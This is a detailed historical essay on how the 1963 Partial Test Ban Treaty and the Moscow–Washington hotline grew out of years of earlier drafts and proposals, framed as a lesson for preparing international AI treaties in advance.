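# Groundwork behind arms control agreements concluded quickly after crises, and the case for preparing AI treaties in advance

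## What happened in 1963 and what counts as groundwork

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union concluded two arms control agreements, the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Moscow–Washington hotline agreement. The treaty, to which Britain was also a party, bans nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The hotline was a direct telegraph link for the two leaders to use in an emergency. Negotiators finished both agreements within ten months of the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, which makes them a standard example of a scare that led quickly to an agreement. But governments had been arguing about a test ban since 1955, and both superpowers had proposed better communications between heads of government before the crisis.

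Groundwork means work from before a crisis that a later negotiation can use, such as draft text, technical findings that both sides accept, or earlier official proposals. A shock is a sudden event that raises political demand for an agreement, and the political window is the limited period afterwards when leaders will accept what they previously refused. How much the groundwork mattered in 1963 is now a practical question because people are preparing treaties for artificial intelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers annotated draft language. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues for optimism about checking limits on the largest AI projects, but only "with certain preparations".

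### The crisis and the fallout

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed launch sites for Soviet nuclear missiles under construction in Cuba. On 22 October President John F. Kennedy announced a naval "quarantine" of the island and demanded that the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles. Five days later a U-2 was shot down over Cuba, and Kennedy's advisers prepared for an attack within days. On 28 October Khrushchev announced that he would dismantle and remove the missiles. Kennedy had offered a guarantee not to attack Cuba, and his brother Robert had secretly told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles in Turkey would also be removed. *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, by the State Department's Office of the Historian, traces both 1963 agreements to the crisis. The two leaders set up the hotline because they had struggled to understand each other's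 intentions, and they began to reconsider the arms race because they had come close to nuclear war.

The test ban addressed an older problem, the fallout from nuclear tests. A nuclear explosion in the open air throws radioactive debris into the upper atmosphere, and rain brings it down, often thousands of kilometres away. In March 1954 the United States exploded a device at Bikini atoll in the Pacific that yielded 15 megatons (the force of 15 million tons of TNT), though its designers had expected 8. The debris reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and the crew fell ill with radiation sickness. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents, cites a later government study that tentatively attributed more than 11,000 American cancer deaths to fallout from the tests of the 1950s.

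Nuclear testing was heaviest just before the treaty. *Long-range transport of radiocaesium derived from global fallout and the Fukushima accident* (Aoyama, 2018) reports that atmospheric explosions from 1945 to 1980 totalled 440 megatons, of which 257 came in 1961 and 1962. Because debris lingers in the stratosphere, the fallout peaked a little later. In Tokyo the yearly deposit of radioactive caesium rose from 811 becquerels per square metre in 1962 to 1,930 in 1963, the highest figure of the whole testing era, although atmospheric testing had largely stopped by then. So governments in 1963 were under pressure from fallout as well as from the missile crisis.

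### From proposal to entry into force

An arms control agreement can pass through eight stages. A government makes a proposal. Experts may then meet to settle matters of fact, such as how small an explosion a seismometer can detect. Someone writes a draft, and negotiators bargain over it. When they finish, they initial the text. After that, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, no state can change the provisions on its own. States then sign the treaty. If it is subject to ratification, a state that has signed is not yet bound, but it must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratification is the state's consent to be bound. The time between signing and ratifying lets a government win approval at home, which in the United States requires two thirds of the Senate. Finally, the treaty enters into force when the conditions it sets are met.

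Not every agreement needs all eight. A memorandum of understanding, a less formal instrument typically used for technical matters, requires no ratification. The hotline agreement took this form and entered into force on the day the two delegates signed it.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty took longer to reach, though it has only five articles, all reproduced in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. Article I bans nuclear weapon tests and "any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and forbids parties to help or encourage anyone else to carry them out. The ban on other explosions covers peaceful ones, which nobody could reliably tell apart from weapon tests. Underground explosions remain legal unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the country's own borders. Article II gives each of the three original parties a veto over amendments. Article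 III opens the treaty to all states and makes entry into force depend on ratification by those three. Article IV sets no end date but lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. Article V covers the treaty's languages and the custody of its text.

The five articles contain no provisions for verification, which means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. They include no monitoring posts, control commission or on-site inspections by foreign or international inspectors. Each side relied on its national technical means, its own instruments for watching the others from outside their territory.

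### One timeline and three clocks

Most of the test ban dates below come from the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. The hotline dates come from the official history printed with the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), a Geneva press report in the N.Z. Press Association's *U.S. Cool To U.K. "Hot Line" Interest*, and the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*.

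| Date | Test ban | Hotline |
|---|---|---|
| 1954–55 | The Soviet Union includes an end to tests in a disarmament plan (May 1955) | The Soviet Union proposes safeguards against surprise attack (1954) |
| July–August 1958 | Experts from eight countries meet in Geneva on how to detect tests | |
| 31 October 1958 – 29 January 1962 | The three powers negotiate in Geneva without result | |
| April–July 1962 | | Each superpower puts better communications between heads of government into its general disarmament plan |
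| 27 August 1962 | The United States and Britain table a limited and a comprehensive draft | |
| 28 October 1962 | The missile crisis ends | The missile crisis ends |
| 12 December 1962 | | The United States proposes the link as a measure that could stand alone |
| 5–9 April 1963 | | The Soviet Union accepts the idea; direct talks open |
| 10 June 1963 | Kennedy announces three-power talks in Moscow | |
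| 20 June 1963 | | Signature and entry into force |
| 2 July 1963 | Khrushchev calls for a ban that leaves out underground tests | |
| 15 July 1963 | The Moscow talks open | |
| 25 July 1963 | Initialling | |
| 5 August 1963 | Signature | |
| 30 August 1963 | | Washington sends the first test message |
| 24 September 1963 | The Senate approves the treaty by 80 votes to 19 | |
| 10 October 1963 | Entry into force | |

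How fast the treaty looks depends on where one starts counting.

| Clock starts at | To initialling | To signature | To entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert talks, July 1958 | 5 years | 5 years 1 month | 5 years 3 months |
| End of the crisis, 28 October 1962 | 270 days | 281 days | 347 days |
| Opening of the Moscow talks, 15 July 1963 | 10 days | 21 days | 87 days |

"Ten days" and "five years" are therefore both true. The Moscow talks took up about 0.5 per cent of the time between the first meeting of experts and the initialled text. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* gives twelve days instead of ten, which is right if the count starts when the Western delegations reached Moscow and includes both the first and last days. The communiqué in the American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement by the Heads of Delegations* (1963) dates their arrival to 14 July.

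Negotiators initialled the treaty 270 days after Khrushchev backed down, and 260 of those days passed before the delegations met. Explaining the speed of 1963 therefore means explaining both the months three governments took to get from the crisis to the negotiating table and the days they took to settle the wording, which may have different causes. Signature, Senate hearings, floor debate and ratification took another 77 days, nearly eight times as long as the negotiations in Moscow.

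The two governments signed the hotline agreement 235 days after the crisis ended and 72 days after direct talks opened. They needed another 71 days to get the machines running. The hotline agreement was by far the smaller of the two, but negotiating it took seven times as long as the Moscow talks on the treaty.

### Four kinds of groundwork

The time spent negotiating doesn't measure how much of the work was later used. Between 1958 and 1962, negotiators spent most of their effort on a comprehensive ban, which would also have covered underground tests, and they never got it. "Groundwork" can mean four different things, and separating them helps show what those years contributed.

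Agreed technical findings are statements of fact that experts from both sides have accepted, so diplomats don't have to argue over them again. In 1958, experts meeting in Geneva produced the main set for the test ban, which covered the kinds and sizes of explosion that instruments could detect. Such findings don't specify what either side should give up. They can also be undermined, as the findings on underground tests were within months, when American scientists announced new data.

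Draft text is language that negotiators could sign as it stands or after editing. The limited draft of August 1962 is an obvious example. A subcommittee of the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, the standing forum that had opened in Geneva that March, discussed it together with a comprehensive draft. The American delegate, Arthur Dean, begins to explain both proposals "in treaty form" in a United Nations meeting record, starting with what each party would have to prohibit and prevent. By then the Soviet side had clauses to study well before it wanted them.

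An official proposal already known to the other side can be much less than a draft, even a single sentence in a speech or a plan. It helps because the other government is not surprised by the idea and has had time to check it for hidden disadvantages. According to Burr and Montford, the United States had raised a test ban limited to the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans in 1959, 1961 and 1962. The groundwork for the hotline was mainly of this kind. Before the crisis, the idea existed as a line or two about communications in much larger disarmament plans.

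Outsiders most easily overlook the work of preparing for a treaty's approval at home. In 1963 there was a real danger that the Senate would reject a test ban treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, argued that April that only tests "in all environments" could keep the country ahead in nuclear weapons, and their testimony against a treaty would have doomed it. They later supported the treaty on conditions that included better national means of monitoring. Some of the preparation predated the crisis, including years of campaigning by anti-nuclear groups and pressure from senators like Hubert Humphrey. But the White House ran its main campaign for votes after the treaty was signed, so only part of this work counts as groundwork in the strict sense of work done before the shock. The hotline agreement was a memorandum and needed no Senate vote.

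### Three explanations of the speed

One explanation for the speed is that the groundwork was ready. According to ADST (2016), the American diplomatic oral history association, the Moscow talks took relatively little time because they reflected nearly a decade of deliberations. The U.S. Department of State likewise says that long years of discussion had narrowed the disagreements. If that is right, the treaty of August 1963 should follow the earlier draft closely, and the negotiators in Moscow should have spent their ten days on the few points that the draft had left open or that one side had newly raised. In other cases, governments that face a crisis without a draft should take longer to reach an agreement, or miss the political opportunity altogether.

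Another explanation is that the leaders had changed their minds. According to Burr and Montford, Khrushchev flatly rejected a limited ban until the late spring of 1963, and the deadlock ended after secret correspondence and then Kennedy's conciliatory speech at American University in June. On this view, the draft could have sat unused in Geneva for another five years if the leaders had not changed their minds. One would then expect the date of an agreement to depend on when leaders become willing, with little connection to when the text was finished, and willing leaders to move fast even with almost nothing on paper. The missile crisis need not have been what changed their minds. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks quotes a telegram of 18 July from the chief American negotiator, Averell Harriman, who theorized that Khrushchev wanted the treaty mostly to isolate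 China, with which he was quarrelling. If Harriman was right, an agreement might have come in 1963 without any shock.

The remaining explanation is that the three governments cut the scope down to what was easy. According to the JFK Library, leaving out underground tests removed the need for the on-site inspections that worried the Kremlin. On the first day in Moscow, Khrushchev said he would permit no inspection of any kind. Harriman and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, saw no use in arguing, so they recorded their preference for a comprehensive ban and went on to the limited one. Kennedy (1963) had described the hotline in similar terms a month earlier, as "a limited but practical step forward". If scope explains the speed, narrow agreements should come quickly whether or not anyone has drafted them beforehand, broad ones should be slow despite good drafts and willing leaders, and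 whatever the parties leave out should stay unsettled for a long time.

The summer of 1963 alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations, because a draft existed, Khrushchev had changed his position, and underground tests had been left out of the ban, all in the same few weeks. The explanations also overlap. Limiting a ban to its easy part requires knowing which part is easy, which here meant knowing which tests each side could detect without entering the other's territory. Scientists and diplomats had been working on that since 1958.

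## How the draft of August 1962 became the treaty of August 1963

The Moscow negotiators worked mainly from the limited draft of August 1962, a four-page text catalogued as the United Nations' *Draft treaty* (1962). Comparing its six articles with the five the governments signed a year later shows fairly directly how much of this groundwork they used.

### Offers and drafts before August 1962

President Dwight Eisenhower was the first to offer a limited ban. In April 1959, when the Geneva talks had stalled over inspection, he proposed to Khrushchev in a letter that they first end tests in the atmosphere, up to a height of 50 kilometres, and deal with the rest later. Khrushchev refused. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, tried again on 3 September 1961, two days after the Soviet Union resumed testing. They proposed that the three governments immediately stop atmospheric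 tests that produced fallout, without inspection, and Khrushchev refused again.

These offers were short messages without treaty text. They had no visible effect on Moscow, but they committed some people in Washington to an atmospheric ban. John McCone, who directed the CIA in 1963, had chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission under Eisenhower. In July 1963 Lewis Strauss, his predecessor at the commission, told McCone he was unhappy about the coming treaty. McCone answered that he could not oppose an atmospheric ban now because he had favoured one ever since Eisenhower first suggested it. The exchange appears in the notes to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963).

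In April 1961 the United States and Britain tabled a full draft treaty that would have banned all but the smaller underground tests and set up an international organization to police the ban. The Soviet Union replied in November with a draft that banned every test and left each country to monitor the others with its own instruments. The test ban subcommittee of the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, made up of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, started from these two drafts in March 1962 and had held 18 meetings by the beginning of June (Zorin and Dean, 1962, *Report to the United Nations Disarmament Commission*). That April, eight non-aligned countries offered a compromise memorandum, which the Soviet Union was willing to accept as the basis for negotiation but the two Western powers would accept only as one basis among others. By the summer each side had written a comprehensive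 ban that the other would not sign, and neither had tabled a treaty text for a limited one.

### Two drafts and two refusals

The Western powers submitted two new drafts on 27 August 1962 and said they would sign either. Arthur Dean explained them to the subcommittee the next day, in a speech printed in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twenty-Fourth Meeting* (1962).

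The comprehensive draft was mostly about verification. It set up a fifteen-member commission, with four members from the Western side, four from the Soviet bloc and seven from other countries. The commission would run or supervise three classes of detection station. When it could not identify a seismic event, the other side could ask for an on-site inspection, up to a fixed number each year. Dean was ready to let the inspectors fly to the site in Soviet planes with Soviet pilots, on routes the Soviet government chose, and to restrict their use of cameras and binoculars on the way. The Soviet delegate, Vasily Kuznetsov, replied that the draft only restated the old demand for obligatory inspection, which he said had military and political motives unrelated to checking a ban.

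The limited draft omitted the commission, the stations and the inspections, but its central obligation used the same language as the comprehensive draft's. Each party would "prohibit and prevent" tests at any place under its jurisdiction or control, and would refrain from "causing, encouraging, or in any way participating in" tests elsewhere. Underground tests remained lawful as long as their debris stayed inside the testing country's borders. A party could withdraw if another party had broken the treaty, if a state outside the treaty had endangered the party's security by testing, or if a test that nobody could attribute had done so. It had to call for a conference and explain its reasons, and could give notice only later. Dean said that such a treaty would not take long to negotiate.

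Kuznetsov objected that banning only three kinds of test would make the fourth, underground testing, legal and move the arms race underground. He read back a list Dean had given eleven days earlier of what small underground tests could achieve, including the development of wholly new weapons. The British delegate, Joseph Godber, answered with an analogy about four unmarried mothers. If one could trace three of the fathers and arrange three weddings, he said, the fourth mother would be no worse off. Kuznetsov said the analogy was out of place, and he would not accept a treaty that permitted any underground explosions.

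In that meeting he did not object to the limited draft's clauses on debris, on helping other countries to test, or on withdrawal. So when the Soviet government decided in 1963 that it could accept a treaty that allowed underground tests, it had stated no objection to most of the text.

### Ten days in Moscow

Harriman wanted to start from the August 1962 draft. When the American and British delegations met in London on 12 July, Hailsham questioned the draft, but Harriman insisted on presenting it to Khrushchev, according to the notes to Harriman's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom* (1963). Hailsham gave way easily because his instructions were to accept whatever the American and Soviet governments agreed on a limited ban. Duncan Wilson, an official on the British delegation, thought his own side was badly prepared. According to *Memorandum from Barnett to Sullivan, July 30*,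 Wilson said that Hailsham had been briefed for a couple of hours, while the Americans had apparently spent a full month preparing and had two experienced treaty draftsmen, Adrian Fisher and John McNaughton.

Khrushchev received both delegations in the Kremlin on the afternoon of 15 July. He gave them two Soviet drafts, one for a test ban in the three environments and one for a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev asked whether they wanted to read the papers first or sign them unread. Harriman handed over copies of the August 1962 draft, remarking that it was somewhat longer and covered some further points. The Soviet officials looked through it on the spot. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, noticed a provision for explosions for peaceful purposes, and his colleague Valerian Zorin noticed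 that it did not mention France.

The Soviet draft named France as an original party, although France had its own nuclear weapons programme and was not at the talks. Harriman and Hailsham said they could not negotiate for an absent government. Khrushchev agreed to remove the reference but reserved the right to reconsider if France did not join the treaty. According to the Office of the Historian, Harriman also concluded that Khrushchev would go ahead with the test ban even without the non-aggression pact. He was right, but Gromyko took eight days to confirm it.

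On 16 July Gromyko went through the Western draft point by point. By Harriman's account in *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17*, he accepted four provisions: the ban on underground tests that spread debris abroad, the promise not to help others test, the three original parties' veto over amendments, and entry into force after ratification. He asked the West to drop Article III, the withdrawal clause, and Article II, which would have allowed peaceful nuclear explosions, such as blasting a canal, if all three original parties consented or under a more involved procedure that the West had not yet presented. Gromyko argued that both articles would weaken the treaty in the public's eyes.

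Hailsham conceded that it was hard to talk about divorce while entering a marriage. But the Soviet Union already had France in mind as a reason to withdraw, and the United States had China, and as a lawyer he preferred to write the conditions down. Harriman argued that the Senate might attach its own reservations if the treaty had no withdrawal clause.

Hailsham had also noticed that the Soviet draft banned only weapon tests, so it would have permitted the peaceful explosions that Gromyko did not want to mention. The Western Article I had been written on the assumption that Article II would deal with peaceful explosions separately. Harriman said that if Article II were dropped, Article I would have to cover all nuclear explosions.

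A drafting committee took this up at eleven the next morning. Semyon Tsarapkin led for the Soviets, Fisher led for the Americans, and an official named Darwin represented Britain. The State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17* shows that by the time the full delegations met at three, the committee had agreed on the text of Article I except for the cross-reference to the exception in Article II. The ban now covered "any other nuclear explosion" as well as weapon tests. In *Telegram 183 from Moscow, July 18*, Harriman and Fisher judged that they could reach agreement on the test ban once they had settled the question of withdrawal, though Gromyko might delay the details to get his pact.

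Washington had already approved trading Article II for a withdrawal clause, but it then asked Harriman to try to save the half of the article that depended on unanimous consent. Harriman replied in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* that he had tried that and failed. On 17 July he therefore offered the trade, with a new version of the withdrawal clause that he suggested calling a "duration clause". It opened with the hope that the treaty would last indefinitely and that every state would join. A party could still leave only because of a violation or a prohibited explosion by a non-party. Gromyko observed that the substance had not changed, but said he would consider it.

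The State Department's *Telegram 211 from Moscow, July 18* records the Soviet answer of 18 July. Gromyko read out his own withdrawal clause, on the understanding that peaceful explosions were now out of the treaty. The clause did not mention violators and allowed a state to leave, with notice, if "extraordinary circumstances" required it.

The Americans had demanded a withdrawal clause but found the Soviet wording too broad. On 19 July Harriman asked Gromyko to replace "extraordinary circumstances" with a reference to a nuclear explosion in the prohibited environments, and offered to drop Article II if the Soviet side agreed. Gromyko refused. According to the State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*, he objected to any wording that pointed at a possible violator, and Harriman hinted that the talks might break down over the point. Gromyko also said that everyone would understand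 the broad phrase to mean explosions, so the dispute was largely about the treaty's public wording.

Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Harriman to hold out against the Soviet version. In *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Rusk called it a "totally illusory arrangement" because a party could cancel the treaty on 90 days' notice for any reason. He also gave Harriman the legal argument that any state has the power to break a treaty when its supreme interests are at stake, but has a right to withdraw only if another party has violated the treaty, international law recognizes an exception, or the treaty provides for withdrawal.

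Work on the preamble went faster. On 17 July the Americans had tried to remove the words "including nuclear weapons" from the Soviet text and to tie general disarmament to stronger peacekeeping institutions. Two days later they gave up both points and proposed a package built from parts of the Soviet draft. *Telegram 224 from Moscow, July 19*, by Harriman and Fisher, contains wording almost identical to that of the final preamble. The same day the Soviets presented a complete second draft, which put the positions reached so far into treaty form.

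Gromyko brought the compromise on withdrawal to the session of Saturday, 20 July. The extraordinary circumstances justifying withdrawal would now have to be "related to the contents of the treaty". He also accepted the American language on disarmament in the preamble. But his composite draft added a passage to Article I on how a future treaty should treat underground explosions that leak debris. Hailsham called it unintelligible. According to the State Department's *Telegram 239 from Moscow, July 20*, Harriman complained that Washington had discussed these matters for many months and now faced "brand new language", which he could not accept without asking his government.

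Officials in Washington met on Sunday and found the new withdrawal formula acceptable. McCone, who wrote up the meeting, urged that the treaty text not refer to underground tests at all, and the others agreed. But on Monday, 22 July, Gromyko insisted that Article I leave room for a future comprehensive ban. Harriman preferred to deal with this in the preamble. During a recess, the Americans and British wrote a sentence for Article I that mentions "all such explosions underground", and the Soviets accepted it with small changes.

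The State Department's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22* records that the negotiators settled almost everything else that afternoon. Harriman accepted the Russian text of the Soviet withdrawal clause unchanged and asked only that the English translation say "extraordinary events" instead of "extraordinary circumstances" and "subject matter" instead of "contents". Gromyko agreed that a simple majority of parties, including the original three, could amend the treaty. Harriman then stated for the record that a party wanting to dig a canal with nuclear explosives could propose an amendment. Gromyko promised to consider one, without committing himself in advance.

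The pact was the last large obstacle. On 17 July the Western side proposed adding a guarantee of access to West Berlin, and Gromyko reacted angrily. On the 18th he asked for the pact and the treaty to be signed at the same time, and on the 19th he called the pact the main difficulty in the negotiations. Harriman and Hailsham kept answering that they had no authority to bind their NATO allies. Harriman reported in *Telegram 274 from Moscow, July 23* that in a private talk after Monday's session they argued that signing the test ban first would make it easier to win support for a pact. The next day Gromyko dropped the link between the pact and the treaty. According to Harriman, in *Telegram 295 from Moscow, July 23*, he asked in exchange for a paragraph in the communiqué and for assurances that the American and British governments would take the idea up with their allies in good faith.

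### A late alarm over four words

The text was finished by then, but officials in Washington had noticed that its ban on "any other nuclear explosion", read literally, might forbid using nuclear weapons in a war. At a White House meeting on 24 July, George Ball, the under secretary of state, feared opponents would say that an administration that had drafted this treaty so poorly could not be trusted to draft any. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought a better phrase would be worth two more days in Moscow. The delegation telephoned to say that changing the wording would do more harm than leaving it, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*.

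Kennedy did not change the text. In a later telegram, Rusk told Harriman to mention casually to Gromyko that the treaty did not affect the right of self-defence, and to delay only if Gromyko disagreed. Harriman had already explained that his lawyers had noticed the problem before they recommended the wording, but had found no phrase that avoided it.

The August 1962 draft did not have this problem, because its first article dealt with weapon tests and its second with peaceful explosions. The problem arose when the negotiators removed the second article and widened the first to cover peaceful explosions as well. The phrase had been in the text since 17 July, and Rusk had gone over the treaty with three Senate committees without anyone raising the question. Officials had a week to study the new clause, after spending months on those carried over from the earlier draft.

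The delegations were still discussing how several regimes recognized by only one side, including East Germany, could ratify the treaty when they initialled the text. The State Department's list of documents on the talks includes the topic under 25 July. Having three depositary governments helped, since a regime that Washington did not recognize could deliver its ratification papers in Moscow.

### The three texts compared

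The table compares the two drafts with the final text as printed in NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty* (1963). Day 1 is 15 July. A dash means Harriman's reports describe no Soviet clause on the subject.

| Clause | August 1962 draft | Soviet draft of 15 July 1963 | Signed treaty | Who gave way, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prohibition | Tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water; underground tests that spread debris abroad; helping others to test | Weapon tests in the three environments | Same scope as 1962, with a sentence leaving room for a comprehensive ban | Moscow accepted the debris and assistance clauses on day 2; the West accepted Soviet wording on water and the extra sentence on day 8 |
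| "Any other nuclear explosion" | Absent, because Article II covered peaceful explosions | Absent | In both paragraphs of Article I | Moscow accepted the wider ban on day 3 |
| Peaceful explosions | Allowed if all three original parties agree, or under a further procedure | No exception | No exception; a party may propose an amendment | The West offered to drop the exception on day 3 and closed the deal on day 8 |
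| Withdrawal | Three listed grounds, a conference, then notice | None | "Extraordinary events" related to the subject matter; three months' notice | Moscow accepted a clause on day 4; the West accepted Soviet wording on day 8 |
| Accession and France | Open to other states; France not named | France an original party | Open to all states; France not named; three depositaries | Moscow dropped France on day 1 and its bid to be sole depositary by day 5 |
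| Amendment | Two thirds of the parties, including the original three | – | A majority, including the original three | Moscow accepted the veto on day 2 and the simple majority on day 8 |
| Preamble | Western text | General disarmament, naming nuclear weapons | Mostly Soviet, with a reference to United Nations objectives | The West gave up most of its changes on day 5; the two sides agreed the main wording on day 6 |

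### How much the negotiators inherited

Roughly speaking, the 1962 draft supplied most of what the treaty forbids and most of its procedural rules. Five of the draft's six articles have a successor in the treaty, and the one on peaceful explosions was dropped. The prohibition, the amendment rule and the terms for joining and ratifying are revised Western provisions. The passage on underground tests that spread debris seems to have been kept almost word for word. The preamble and the withdrawal clause are mainly Soviet language from July 1963.

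The earlier drafting helped much less with the withdrawal clause, although the West had also arrived with a detailed text for it. The final treaty dropped all three of the draft's grounds for withdrawal, along with the conference. Gromyko accepted the principle of a clause because Harriman persuaded him that the Senate might otherwise reject the treaty, but the wording took four more days to settle. The signed version is looser than the one Dean had presented in Geneva because it lets each party decide for itself whether events have endangered its supreme interests. The prepared clause was useful mainly as a demand that the Americans could trade against Article II.

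The August 1962 draft did not help with the non-aggression pact. Harriman told Gromyko that he had first heard of a link between the pact and the test ban in Khrushchev's speech of 2 July. The Western delegations had no mandate to negotiate a pact, and thirteen other NATO governments would have had to agree to one. The negotiators got past the issue by leaving the pact out of the treaty.

The prepared text also reduced the need to consult Washington. When Gromyko accepted a clause from the 1962 draft, the negotiators could usually settle it at the table because the American government had already cleared it. They had to refer new language on withdrawal and the addition to Article I back to Washington, which took up much of the time between 18 and 22 July.

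Still, the draft probably saved a week or two at most, since lawyers as experienced as Fisher and Tsarapkin could have written a short treaty from nothing in that time. The Soviet government had produced a usable three-environment text by 15 July, and the drafting committee rewrote the central article in a morning. Dean had told the subcommittee in August 1962 that the limited ban could be negotiated within a short time if the governments were determined to have it. He had the draft with him that day, but Kuznetsov rejected it.

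## How the hotline moved from proposal to agreement

No government had put forward a draft hotline agreement before the Cuban Missile Crisis, so the hotline negotiators had far less to work from than Harriman, who took a treaty draft to Moscow. But private advocates had been promoting the idea for a few years.

### Schelling, *Red Alert* and Gorkin

Histories usually credit the idea for the hotline to Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who studied nuclear strategy. *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a technical history of the link, dates his proposal to 1958. That year Peter Bryant published *Red Alert*, a novel in which an American bomber general tries to force his country into war with the Soviet Union. The two governments bargain at the last minute to prevent it, and the story features a direct telephone line.

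In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling (1960) praised the novel as more thoughtful than any nonfiction on how a war might start. He argued that accidents don't cause wars, because somebody still has to decide to attack. A leader might rush that decision after an accident or a false alarm if he thought the other side was about to strike first. It would help if the other government could tell him at once that it knew the event was an accident. If both sides had already gone on high alert, they would also have to work out who should stand down first. Schelling wanted "facilities for quick negotiation" for this, but he didn't specify a telephone or telegraph line.

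In the article, written two years before the crisis, Schelling also made a general case for groundwork. He saw little urgency about arms control in either capital but expected that to change if a scare took both countries to the brink of war. He wrote that governments should prepare for that moment "in ideas and material", because "when arms control is suddenly desired it may not be able to wait".

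In 1961 Schelling was working for the Defense Department. According to *Crisis Communications Between Superpowers* (Thacher, 1990), he brought Henry Owen, a policy planner at the State Department, the idea of a direct connection. Owen convinced a senior colleague, Gerard Smith, who became a strong advocate for it within the administration.

Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, had meanwhile taken the idea to the public. On 20 March 1960 he published an open letter to Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were due to meet in Moscow that June. He asked them to consider a 24-hour telephone line, with interpreters standing by, to prevent an accidental war. Thousands of readers wrote in support. Gorkin also lobbied both candidates in the 1960 presidential election, Kennedy and Richard Nixon, and 27east's *High-Stakes Hotline* describes him buttonholing Khrushchev during a visit to the United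 States. Kennedy, Nixon and Khrushchev all publicly supported the idea.

Their support changed nothing for two years. Thacher lists several sources of American opposition. State Department officials did not want the president talking to the Soviet leader without their knowledge, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned of Russian tricks. The John Birch Society, a far-right group, ran its own letter-writing campaign against the link. Even after the administration accepted the idea, its supporters struggled to make it a priority for the bureaucracy. The Soviet government would discuss direct communications only as part of general disarmament, which in practice meant no progress soon.

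### The official proposals

Governments came to the hotline through their concern about surprise attack. The Soviet Union proposed safeguards against it in 1954, and in 1958, at Western initiative, a Conference of Experts on Surprise Attack met in Geneva. The conference stimulated technical research but recessed without conclusive results, according to the State Department's account of the hotline, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. It produced nothing comparable to the findings that experts on nuclear test detection agreed on in Geneva that year.

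American officials occasionally returned to the problem. In a speech in February 1960, Secretary of State Christian Herter suggested that observers could help during a crisis by verifying that neither side was preparing an attack. He also thought the two countries might exchange information to avoid dangerous misunderstandings about events in outer space.

Communication between leaders entered the official plans in stages. Kennedy's disarmament programme of 25 September 1961 included advance notice of military movements, observation posts at transport centres and air bases, and an international commission to study other risks, among them "failure of communication". The outline treaty that the United States submitted in Geneva on 18 April 1962 proposed "rapid and reliable communications" among heads of government and with the United Nations secretary-general. The Soviet draft of 15 March had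 contained nothing on accidental war. On 16 July the Soviet Union added amendments that included improved communications among the same officials, but it would not separate these measures from the rest of its programme.

The date commonly given for the hotline's origin, 1958, therefore applies only to private suggestions. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, writes that the idea was raised without success as early as that year, which fits the date usually given for Schelling's proposal. The official 1958 conference was about surprise attack, and the first official proposal for better communications between leaders in the State Department's account dates from April 1962. *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* credits the Soviet Union with publicly floating a direct line in 1954, but the State Department describes that year's proposal only as safeguards against surprise attack. The official groundwork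 was therefore only six months old when the missile crisis began.

### What the missile crisis showed

During the crisis, Washington took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode the roughly 3,000-word message in which Khrushchev first offered a settlement. By the time the White House had written and edited a reply, Moscow had sent a second, tougher message. Kennedy and his advisers then had to guess what Khrushchev wanted from two contradictory letters. According to Time, some other exchanges between the Kremlin and the White House took as long as seven hours.

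Khrushchev, too, found diplomatic channels slow. On 27 October he broadcast a reply to Kennedy on Radio Moscow rather than wait for them to deliver it (Simon and Simon, 2020, *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*). The Soviet government also used public radio to announce that it was withdrawing the missiles. Broadcasting was fast, but it let anyone listen to the negotiation.

The machines installed in 1963 could send 66 words a minute. At that speed, the 3,000-word message would have arrived in about 45 minutes, and the equipment would have decoded it automatically. Someone would still have had to translate it, and Khrushchev's two letters would still have been inconsistent, but Kennedy could have asked him which one he meant and expected an answer the same day.

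Before October 1962, the case for a direct line rested on novels and hypothetical accidents. During the crisis, both leaders experienced the delays in communication themselves. They learned little about the solution that Gorkin's readers didn't already know, but the crisis made a direct line urgent enough to overcome the objections in Washington.

### From the December paper to the signature

On 12 December 1962, 45 days after the crisis ended, the United States submitted a working paper titled *Reduction of the Risk of War Through Accident, Miscalculation, or Failure of Communication* to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee. The paper described how a government could mistake an accident or an unauthorized act for a deliberate attack and respond too quickly and too strongly. It proposed several remedies, including communications links between major capitals.

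The link had been proposed before, but the United States now offered it separately. The paper presented its measures as opportunities for early agreement, which governments could adopt together or one at a time. The committee's report, published by the United Nations, lists the paper under collateral measures, meaning steps that governments could agree on before general disarmament.

The American paper also avoided a possible argument about when leaders should use the link. It suggested reserving the link for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal consultation, but said that listing every situation in advance was neither necessary nor desirable.

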